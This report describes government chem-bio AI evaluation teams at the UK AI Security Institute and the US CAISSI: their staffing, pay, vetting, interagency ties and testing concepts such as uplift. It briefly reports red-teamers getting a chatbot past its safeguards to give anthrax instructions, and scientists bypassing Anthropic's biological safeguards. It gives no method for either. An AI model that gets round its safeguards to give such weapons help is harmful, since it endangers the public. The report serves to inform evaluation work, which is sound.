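# Chemical and biological evaluation teams inside government AI security institutes

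## What are these teams, and why did governments set them up?

A government AI institute is a public research body that tests advanced AI models and tells the rest of government what it finds. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Both institutes have staff who run chem-bio evaluations, which test AI models for chemistry and biology capabilities relevant to weapons misuse. Some cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others cover biological AI tools, specialised models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins.

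### How an institute differs from its neighbours

Neither institute is a regulator that can set binding rules and punish firms for breaking them. AISI describes itself as a research organisation, and CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with companies. Congress has enacted no legislation that creates broad regulatory authority over AI, in the biological sciences or elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). CAISSI's duties, listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

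A developer's own safety team does much of the same testing, but on its employer's products. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for assessing and reducing risks from its models, including chemical and biological risks. Company staff get to a model first and usually know it best, but they work for the firm that wants to sell it. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers should test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency, which suggests that at least one company sees limits to testing its own models.

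Private evaluators are a third group doing related work. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company in San Francisco, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. The company published it through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Public and private testing therefore overlap, although the private firm has no public mandate.

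### The two worries

People who work on biosecurity at first sorted the risks from AI into two groups. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) traces the division to work by Sandbrink in 2023. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, might "raise the floor" by putting biological knowledge within reach of people with little training. Biological AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design more dangerous pathogens than they could before.

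The two worries call for different tests. For the first, evaluators check whether a chatbot's advice is correct and whether a beginner could act on it. For the second, they test how well a specialised tool predicts or designs molecules, and whether it lets a skilled user do something they otherwise couldn't. CAISSI's Chem/Bio team lists both among its activities, which cover "biomolecular prediction and design" as well as evaluations meant to show effects on national security.

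Righetti and his co-authors argue that the division is now breaking down because of agents, which are language models that write code and carry out long, multi-step tasks. There is evidence that an agent can operate a biological AI tool on a user's behalf. That raises the floor, since a novice no longer has to learn the tool. It may also raise the ceiling, since an expert can generate and test far more designs in the same time. If they are right, a team that tests chatbots and protein models separately could miss what the two can do together.

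The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers play down what AI can currently do in the biosciences, and that somebody would have to synthesise and test any AI-generated design to know whether it worked. This is a fair objection to reading too much into a model's output, but it applies more to the worry that AI could help create new weapons than to the worry that it could help novices repeat something already known to work, since that doesn't require a new design.

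### Five terms

A school experiment, measuring the vitamin C in orange juice, is enough to show what the main terms mean. The numbers below are invented.

A *capability* is something a model can do when nothing prevents it, such as writing a correct method for the juice experiment.

A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal or a filter on its outputs. As a harmless example, a school's AI chemistry tutor might be set to refuse to write pupils' lab reports. It can still write them, and will if the setting fails, so an evaluator has to measure capability and safeguards separately. Safeguards do fail in practice. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some people had got around its models' biological safeguards, including those that block access from certain regions. These people were working scientists, and the company did not claim they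 meant harm, so a breach of a safeguard is poor evidence of what someone intends.

*Uplift* is how much better a person performs with an AI model than with only other resources, such as the internet. Suppose 40 pupils do the experiment with only a web browser, and 20 get the right answer. Another 40 have a browser and a model, and 28 get it right. The success rate rises from 50% to 70%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that only repeats the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if it sounds expert.

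The *expert baseline* is the score human specialists get on the test given to the model. If food chemists average 70% on a set of questions about the juice experiment, a model that scores 80% has exceeded the baseline. Without the chemists' score, 80% might only mean that the questions were easy.

A *wet lab* is a laboratory where people do physical experiments with chemicals or living material. In the example, it is the bench with the flask and the juice. A score above the expert baseline does not by itself establish uplift, because a model can outscore the chemists on every written question while the pupil at the bench still misreads the scale.

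### Names and dates

Both institutes have changed their names, the American one twice, and the older names still turn up in documents.

| Country | Name | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | since February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to September 2026 |
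| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | since September 2026 |

The Commerce Department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute within days of President Biden signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in October 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, renaming the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

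The latest name change came with a federal order on terminology, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. NIST's page *Careers at CAISSI*, updated the next day, carries the new name, so the change had happened by 30 September at the latest. The link to the order is an inference, but a safe one, because the timing fits and the careers page refers to entering "a new era of Super Intelligence", which is close to the order's title. The new name keeps the old initials and adds one letter, whereas simply swapping the terms would have given "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

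CAISSI tests the same kind of system as before the renaming, and when NIST writes of "SI systems", it means the models that AISI calls AI. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but under the order, SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a fuller definition for Congress. Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on departmental websites in December.

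Under its present name, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI also assesses the AI systems of US rivals, including for hidden backdoors. AISI describes its mission more broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it works on ways to measure and reduce those risks.

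### For and against in-house staff

Secrecy is one reason for governments to employ their own chem-bio testers rather than leave the testing to the companies or buy all of it from contractors. Whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon depends partly on which steps people have failed at in the past, and some of that knowledge is classified. An outside chemist can check that an answer is correct, but may have no way of knowing whether it supplies what earlier attempts lacked. According to the contracting news site OrangeSlices, CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part. Many of them also give feedback through TRAINS, an interagency taskforce that the centre leads. However, CAISI's own mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Secrecy means a government needs testers with security clearances,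 but they might work just as well in a defence laboratory or an intelligence agency as in an AI institute.

In public, officials like to justify these teams by their independence. Chris Fall, then newly appointed as director of CAISI, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI when he announced the May agreements. A company that finds a dangerous capability in its own model may have to delay or restrict a product, while a civil servant who finds the same thing loses no sales. But an in-house team can be independent of developers and still depend heavily on the government of the day. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a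 "tiny" division that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Such a team also depends on developers for access to their models, which in the US they give voluntarily.

The ability to compare models seems a stronger reason for having these teams. A developer's safety team mostly tests its own models with its own questions, so two companies' published scores may not measure the same thing. An institute can give every model the same test. AISI has done this in cybersecurity, where it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A chem-bio team can make similar comparisons, and CAISI's remit also covers foreign models. A private evaluator could compare models already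 on sale, but would need each company's consent to test unreleased ones. The US centre already has agreements with five companies.

The drawback of these teams is their cost. AISI has over 100 technical staff across its subjects, and what it calls substantial funding and computing resources. Chemistry and biology are among the more expensive subjects to cover, because the work needs people who understand both laboratory work and language models, and any study beyond written questions also needs a wet lab.

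Critics can also point to duplication. The large developers already test for these risks, and OpenAI pays outsiders up to $50,000 for finding general weaknesses in ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Work also overlaps within the US government. A June 2026 order on cybersecurity has the National Security Agency assess new models against a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Some duplication is deliberate, because institutes exist largely to provide a second measurement by someone with no stake in the product. The overlap is wasteful only where two public bodies investigate the same question and don't share their findings.

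Hiring may be the most practical difficulty. AISI says its structure lets it "operate like a startup", and NIST describes CAISI as a startup within government, presumably because applicants don't expect government to work that way. CAISI employs only US citizens and generally wants them in its offices in Washington or San Francisco. On 30 September 2026, it listed all six of its teams, including Chem/Bio, as not hiring. Developers now release new models every few months, so a small team that takes half a year to replace a biologist may have to test several models without one.

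## How did the UK build its team, and what does its defence laboratory contribute?

The UK team started with almost nobody. In April 2023 the government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly, and in June Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had roughly 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join.

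Biology was part of the taskforce's purpose early on. In September 2023, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that a model better at biology could make biosecurity threats worse. But the first researchers it hired came from machine learning. Hogarth measured the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October. This measure did not count laboratory experience in biology. The taskforce looked partly to outside partners for biosecurity expertise.

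The AI Safety Institute replaced the taskforce in November 2023 and soon had a chemistry and biology workstream. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, named chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks as the two kinds of misuse to concentrate on. He counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May there were more than 30, and the institute had published its first chem-bio results, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Before changing its name in February 2025, the institute also advertised for a specialist in machine learning applied to biology and chemistry, in the AI Safety Institute's *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, so it was planning to study more than chatbots. In July 2025, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025)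 listed a "standing capability" to evaluate AI-assisted chemical and biological misuse as an achievement.

The best figure for the size of the chem-bio team is "around 20 people", from the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, an undated advertisement for someone to co-lead the team. The advertisement uses the institute's present name, so it must date from after the renaming. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the whole institute had roughly 100 employees. If both figures held at the same time, about one employee in five worked on chemistry and biology. The team was trying to grow in summer 2026, when it advertised for a virologist, a biological-models scientist and a programme manager, and told applicants that it would "hugely scale" its evaluations over the next twelve months.

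The New York Times also reported that the institute had £360 million in government funding, while its US counterpart would receive about $10 million in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the newspaper didn't say what period the British one covers. Neither figure separates out spending on chemistry and biology.

Adam Beaumont, the interim director, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the institute in May 2026. Beaumont had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Leung came from OpenAI and also advised the prime minister on AI. The chem-bio team belongs to the institute's Research Unit and has several technical workstreams and a strategy and delivery group, according to an earlier AISI job advertisement, *Research Scientist*. The team's leads, who are unnamed in AISI's job advertisements, report to the unit's deputy director.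 The contributors to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) include Jonas Sandbrink, presumably the researcher who in 2023 distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological tools, but the list does not include roles.

### Why the tests need so many kinds of people

By August 2026 the small team included machine learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts and people with long experience of chemical and biological policy.

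The New York Times reported that four AISI experts got a chatbot to give instructions for producing anthrax despite its safeguards. Computer scientists can break a safeguard, but they usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. The right person to ask about anthrax is a bacteriologist, because a bacterium causes it. A virologist might miss an error, because viruses multiply only inside living cells and require different laboratory methods.

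The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants its virologist to separate scientifically meaningful answers from those that merely sound plausible (*Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, 2026). For example, instructions for growing baker's yeast could be correct in every sentence and still leave out the step at which beginners fail. Someone who has grown yeast would notice the omission and could write a marking scheme that deducts points for it. Oddly, AISI lists wet-lab experience as desirable rather than essential, although a PhD in virology usually involves a good deal of it.

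The team also includes machine learning researchers, who help ensure that models are set up properly for testing. A badly set up model will score below its real ability, which would lead the team to underestimate the danger. Software engineers build the systems researchers use to run large numbers of tests.

The behavioural scientists probably matter most for measuring uplift, because these studies require recruiting volunteers, dividing them fairly into groups and making sure everyone understands the task. Biologists don't necessarily know how to do this well. Policy specialists help choose questions whose answers could change a decision. AISI wanted a co-lead who would make sure the research answers "critical policy questions", with advice from experts across government.

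The August 2026 list does not include chemists, despite the team's name. The earlier advertisement for a co-lead mentioned chemists among the staff, and AISI asks for people with experience in chemistry and chemical security in the team's 2026 *Expression of Interest*, an open call for applicants. The team may well have chemists whom the short description leaves out, but the posts it advertised by name that summer were for biology.

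### One vacancy in detail

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was looking for a scientist to study specialised biological AI tools. Its job description, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026), is detailed enough to show who could realistically apply.

The scientist would turn vague questions about what a protein-design model makes possible into experiments with measurable results. Good computational scores are only part of the evidence, so the scientist also has to check predictions against published experiments, expert opinion and, where appropriate, outside wet-lab work. Other duties are to study safeguards such as access controls and monitoring, track new models and brief senior officials.

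For this, AISI wants someone who has worked directly with biological machine learning models, writes good Python code and knows enough molecular biology to judge whether a result makes sense. Many biologists lack the first two, and many machine learning engineers lack the third. AISI doesn't ask for a PhD, which leaves room for people who learned the work at a biotech company. (It does ask the virologist for one, or for equivalent practical experience.)

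Applicants send a CV and answer a few questions, then have a screening interview. Those who pass take a technical test at home, which AISI describes only as an exercise in applied expertise and judgement. An AISI specialist then interviews them about their answers. This interview probably matters as much as the test, because applicants may use AI tools, and the interviewer can find out whether they understand what they submitted. They then have a behavioural interview and half an hour with senior leaders. The home test gives skilled people with few publications a chance, but it takes time, and candidates who already have a company offer may not bother.

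Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary has two parts, a base and a technical allowance:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

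The allowance roughly doubles the base salary at Level 4 and comes close to doing so at Level 7, but it doesn't count towards the pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base alone, or about £21,600 at Level 7. If the whole £145,000 counted, the contribution would be about £42,000. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so a promotion from 6 to 7 raises pay by £10,000 to £20,000 but adds nothing to the pension contribution. Someone coming from a company may not mind, but a government scientist whose whole salary is pensionable would find the offer less generous than the headline figure suggests.

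Security vetting further limits who can take the job. The scientist needs Security Check (SC) clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, and must also go through Developed Vetting (DV), a higher level that typically requires around ten years' residence. AISI sponsors both, so applicants don't need clearance to apply, but anyone who fails to get or keep the required clearances loses the job.

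Computational biology is an international field, so the residence rule probably excludes many people who already work in British laboratories. For example, a hypothetical 28-year-old who came to Britain at 18 to study and stayed would have about the ten years of residence that DV calls for. An equally skilled 28-year-old who came at 24 for a PhD in protein design would have only four, too few even for SC under the normal rule. The words "normally" and "typically" leave room for exceptions, but the second candidate could not count on one.

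Residence matters more than nationality for this post. AISI says it may be able to employ people of any nationality, although the application form asks whether candidates are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. But the AI Security Institute's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* role, which involves leading the team's engineers and expanding the team's access to secure computers, offers £125,000 and is open only to British nationals.

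Vetting requirements differ between posts and may be getting stricter. The co-lead post, whose advertisement is undated, required only SC. The programme manager post, advertised in July 2026, "may" require DV, and both scientist posts, advertised a few weeks later, definitely require it. These are different jobs, so AISI may not have changed its policy, but stricter vetting would be consistent with a team that expects to do more classified work.

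The scientist also has to live in the UK, work at least nine days a fortnight and come to the London office three days a week. These conditions rule out most people based in California, where several large AI companies are, as well as professors who want to split their week evenly between AISI and a university.

### What Dstl and the other agencies contribute

AISI wants all this vetting partly because of who the team works with. On 14 February 2025, the day the institute changed its name, the government announced that the institute would partner with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI" (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, 2025). The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons among the institute's concerns, but it didn't tie Dstl to that subject or promise any staff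 or money. Three months before the announcement, Markson's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (2024) reported that Dstl, GCHQ and the institute were already among that laboratory's partners.

Dstl could offer practical knowledge and laboratory work. Its site at Porton Down is the centre of British research into defence against chemical and biological weapons, so its scientists should have a good idea of which steps are hard in practice. They can also work with dangerous materials under controls that a Whitehall office doesn't have. In July 2026, ministers reported £580 million of investment for Porton Down in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), but this money is for a network of national biosecurity centres and shouldn't count as spending on AI tests.

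There is less evidence of what the two organisations do together. The most concrete account is another job description, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026). The manager would handle technical relations with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the national public health body. AISI mentions arranging to share data, doing joint technical work, and settling what the team needs to use classified computers. All three would be useful for chem-bio testing. Shared data could teach graders about some of the past failures that outside chemists don't know about, and a classified computer would let the team store questions too sensitive to keep on an ordinary one.

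However, a job description is evidence of what an employer wants done, which may not have happened yet. In July 2026, 17 months after the partnership was announced, AISI was still working out its requirements for classified computing and wanted the new engineering lead to "build out" the team's access. Part of the arrangement was therefore probably not yet in place.

| Agency | On the public record | Left open |
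|---|---|---|
| Dstl | A partnership to assess frontier AI risks; data sharing and joint technical work among a manager's duties | How many people take part, and whether Dstl scientists write, grade or check any chem-bio test |
| Ministry of Defence | A partner in the same technical work | Which results reach it, and how it uses them |
| UKHSA | A partner in the same technical work | Whether it provides data, staff or only advice |
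| GCHQ | Its director joined the institute's advisory board in 2023; a former GCHQ officer became interim director | Whether the agency has any part in chem-bio tests |

AISI is more open about its cybersecurity work. Its *Blog* has posts about work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. As of late November 2026, none of the titles or summaries listed there mentioned Dstl, the Ministry of Defence or UKHSA. The defence partnership may still be active. AISI has said that it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive, and it would probably keep joint work on biological weapons quiet. Outsiders therefore can't tell how productive the partnership is.

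In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT told Parliament that it doesn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas of risk that belong to other departments. The answer mentions the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. So AISI can measure how much information a model can give about a pathogen, but its parent department doesn't decide how much is dangerous. AISI's links with other agencies therefore matter beyond any help with the tests, since a measurement is of little use if the department responsible for the threat never acts on it.

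Dstl also has a new partner, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. The lab is an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as credits for using their models. The lab belongs to a national initiative with Dstl, UKHSA and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. The announcement refers to AISI as a model for attracting talent but doesn't list it as a member of the initiative.

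According to DSIT's *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, the official who sets up the AI Biosecurity Lab reports to AISI's director and chief technology officer. The same document describes the lab as bringing together government threat data, AI and biology talent and secure computers, which "do not currently sit in one place". If DSIT is right, AISI's chem-bio team doesn't yet have all three. This reporting line is awkward because AISI tests models from the two companies that are the lab's main private backers. AISI doesn't receive the companies' commitments, but its leaders oversee the official who has to secure the lab's funding.

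### Can a civil service compete for these people?

A common objection to government evaluation teams is that the best people will go to AI companies, which pay far more. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), Hogarth called recruiting leading AI researchers the hardest challenge so far and wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

AISI caps pay at £145,000 (about $195,000) for everyone except senior leaders. The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages, and even $2 million would be about ten times the cap. Joining can also require people to give up investments. Hogarth, an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake after he became chair to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion looked possible.

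Researchers joined anyway, including Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. The institute offers things that money doesn't easily buy, such as access to unreleased models from several competing companies at once. These hires are good evidence that a government can recruit some excellent researchers, but weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter, because newspaper profiles of the institute don't include the people who turned it down.

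Keeping people is a separate problem, and two left early. David Krueger, an academic who helped set up the taskforce, returned to university work and advocacy after about six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October 2023, had agreed by February 2024 to work with the institute in some other way. Neither left for an AI company, according to Hogarth, and neither was a chem-bio specialist, so their departures are weak evidence about whether a virologist would stay. But some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to make a career there. Short stays are a problem for a team that has to put new scientists through Developed Vetting.

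AISI can partly get around the pay gap by borrowing staff from other parts of government. For the co-lead post, it accepted civil servants on loan and people on secondment from accredited public bodies, who keep a job to go back to. A Dstl scientist could in principle join this way and bring knowledge that no AI company could get by hiring. It isn't public whether any has done so.

The objection also applies more to some team members than others, because they have different job options. AI companies hire virologists, but most virologists work in universities, hospitals, drug companies and public laboratories, where few people earn millions. For many of them, AISI's offer would probably be a pay rise. The objection is much stronger for the biological-models scientist, who needs the machine learning skills that AI companies pay most for and must also meet residency rules that those companies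 have no reason to impose.

AISI may soon have to compete for staff with the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will want the same mixture of AI and biology expertise. As an independent non-profit, the lab may not have to follow civil service pay scales, but for now they apply to the civil servant who sets it up. DSIT offered £81,000 to £117,800 for that job. Even at the top of the range, the person setting up the £300 million institution would earn less than a Level 6 scientist on AISI's chem-bio team.

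## How did the US build its team, and what has become of it?

On 4 October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute asked the public how to test AI models built for chemistry and biology. Its request, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), is a good guide to what the team originally wanted to study.

The institute was interested mainly in specialised tools. It defined a chem-bio AI model as one that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples ranged from protein design tools to automated platforms that run experiments. It discussed large language models mostly as something that might operate such tools, the combination Righetti and his co-authors later warned about.

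The institute asked how to assess and reduce a model's potential for misuse, what happens when several models work together, and what research should come next. It also asked how the models affect existing defences, such as the checks DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders.

The hardest question for a small team was probably whether one test could work for many kinds of model. A protein design tool returns a sequence or a structure, whereas an automated platform carries out experiments, so a marking scheme for one is useless for the other. If every type of tool needs its own test, a small team can cover only a few types.

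Replies were due by 3 December. NIST planned to post all relevant comments online without redaction, so a biologist who knew of a serious weakness could hardly describe it in a reply. The notice named Stephanie Guerra as the contact and gave a mailbox for biology questions, so somebody at the institute was already handling the subject, though the notice doesn't show how many people were.

### Who does the classified testing

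On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that gave the institute chemical and biological work with deadlines. Within 180 days it had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, including whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. It also had to advise developers on measuring such capabilities, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024).

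The institute was to lead voluntary *unclassified* testing on behalf of the whole government, while other agencies would do classified testing in their own fields. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the National Security Agency (NSA) would cover cyber threats, the Department of Energy would cover nuclear and radiological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security, working with others, would cover chemical and biological threats.

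| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | US AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Chemistry and biology | US AI Safety Institute | Homeland Security, with Energy, the institute and others |

Responsibility for classified work on chemistry and biology was less clear than for the other subjects. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results. The Department of Energy would set up a pilot programme with the facilities for classified tests. The two departments and the institute would write a roadmap together after consulting the Department of Defense. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, officials likewise described the department as leading on nuclear risk but only coordinating on chemical and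 biological threats. Sharing the work makes sense because no single agency has all the knowledge, but it leaves no agency clearly responsible if the tests never happen.

An institute can already ask a model hard questions about biology, but CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank that published the memorandum with comments by its researchers, gave one reason to run classified tests as well. A model often becomes much more capable when its user supplies good data on the exact task, and governments hold much of that data on national security subjects. For example, a model might predict metal fatigue poorly from published papers but well from an aircraft maker's private records. An evaluator with only the papers would underestimate what the model could do for the aircraft maker. In the same way, an unclassified test may show what a model offers a lone amateur but understate what it offers a hostile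 state with its own records.

Classified testing also has a diplomatic risk, because a government that secretly measures how well a model helps with biological weapons can look as if it is developing such weapons. The roadmap therefore had to include safeguards against other countries mistaking the tests for offensive work.

The roadmap was due after 210 days, in May 2025, and the Energy pilot after 270, in July. CNAS had noted that any deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the new administration. The roadmap was meant for the president's national security adviser, not for publication, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone wrote it.

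The Trump administration kept the basic division between unclassified and classified testing. According to NIST, CAISI still leads the unclassified evaluations and must coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. This leaves those agencies to lead any test that uses secret data or compares a model's answers with secret intelligence about who is trying to build which weapons. But the division is now less clear, because the May 2026 agreements with developers also allow classified testing, and CAISI's staff may take part in it without leading it.

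### TRAINS

The institute set up a body to bring these agencies together on 20 November 2024, four weeks after the memorandum. This was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, or TRAINS, which the institute chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, with the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
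- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, with CISA, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's biomedical research agency

Each member of the taskforce agreed to contribute expertise, equipment and other resources. Together they would develop new tests, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. The taskforce covered chemical and biological security from the start, along with nuclear security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

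According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, developers give models to CAISI for testing, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by then, but NIST didn't say how many covered chemistry or biology.

Such feedback could let an unclassified chem-bio test benefit from classified knowledge without containing any. In a hypothetical case, CAISI's biologists write 100 questions about laboratory technique, and a model does best on the 30 about preparing equipment. A Homeland Security analyst knows from studying real cases that equipment has rarely been the obstacle. The analyst can't explain why to people without clearance, but can advise them to give those 30 questions less weight.

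TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST doesn't list the newcomers. The size of the increase depends on how one counts, because the subtitle of the founding announcement mentions six bodies, but one of them, the NSA, is part of another, the Department of Defense.

The taskforce's work on chemistry and biology is much harder to establish. Neither of the two NIST announcements describes a chem-bio test that taskforce members have run or identifies which of them work on the subject. TRAINS outlasted a change of president, which is some evidence that the agencies find it useful, but a group that rarely met could have lasted just as easily.

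### The Chem/Bio team

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 but kept it inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers that month. A month later, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI seventeen tasks. One was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with agencies with expertise in biological threats. In the plan, the administration also directed federal agencies, including CAISI, to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

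CAISI did not always emphasise biology when describing its work. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Chem-bio testing doesn't fit clearly under any of them. However, the list was only a slide in a presentation, and NIST's budget officials did mention chemical and biological threats three months later.

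According to the careers page that NIST updated on 30 September 2026, the Chem/Bio team evaluates computational capabilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules. It creates benchmarks to track how well chemical and biological models perform and how useful they are. It also develops and runs tests to understand the effects on national security, and works with specialists in government, companies and evaluation organisations to improve its methods.

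These duties include neither wet-lab work nor experiments with volunteers, though the Chem/Bio team might commission laboratory work from others. The page mentions uplift studies under Applied Systems, another of CAISSI's six teams, which uses them to measure how much AI improves productivity. As the page describes it, the Chem/Bio team studies models at a computer, while AISI's UK team has behavioural scientists on its staff.

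The other teams do work that a chem-bio test would need. Frontier Assessment works with developers on their unreleased models and also assesses foreign models. Partnerships manages the agreements with developers, and Agent Security studies jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The Cyber team has nearly the same duties as Chem/Bio in its own field. NIST describes the teams as small and says they often work together, so more people may contribute to a chem-bio test than are on the Chem/Bio team.

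CAISSI employs only US citizens, whereas AISI gives more weight to how long someone has lived in the UK. A Canadian computational biologist who had lived in London for ten years could probably apply for AISI's biological-models post, but after ten years in Boston the same scientist would still need US citizenship to become a CAISSI employee. This restriction seems inconsistent with Biden's memorandum, which made attracting foreign technical talent a national security priority. CAISSI also expects its staff to work in person, though it may make other arrangements for people who are not regular employees.

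The rules matter little for now, because none of the six teams was hiring on 30 September. Earlier in the year, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to get in touch about federal jobs, guest researcher posts and other arrangements. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that the centre wanted them because its work was expanding. NIST gives no reason for the change. Applied Systems still takes part in a research fellowship run by the National Academies, but the page lists no such route into Chem/Bio.

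### Money and departures

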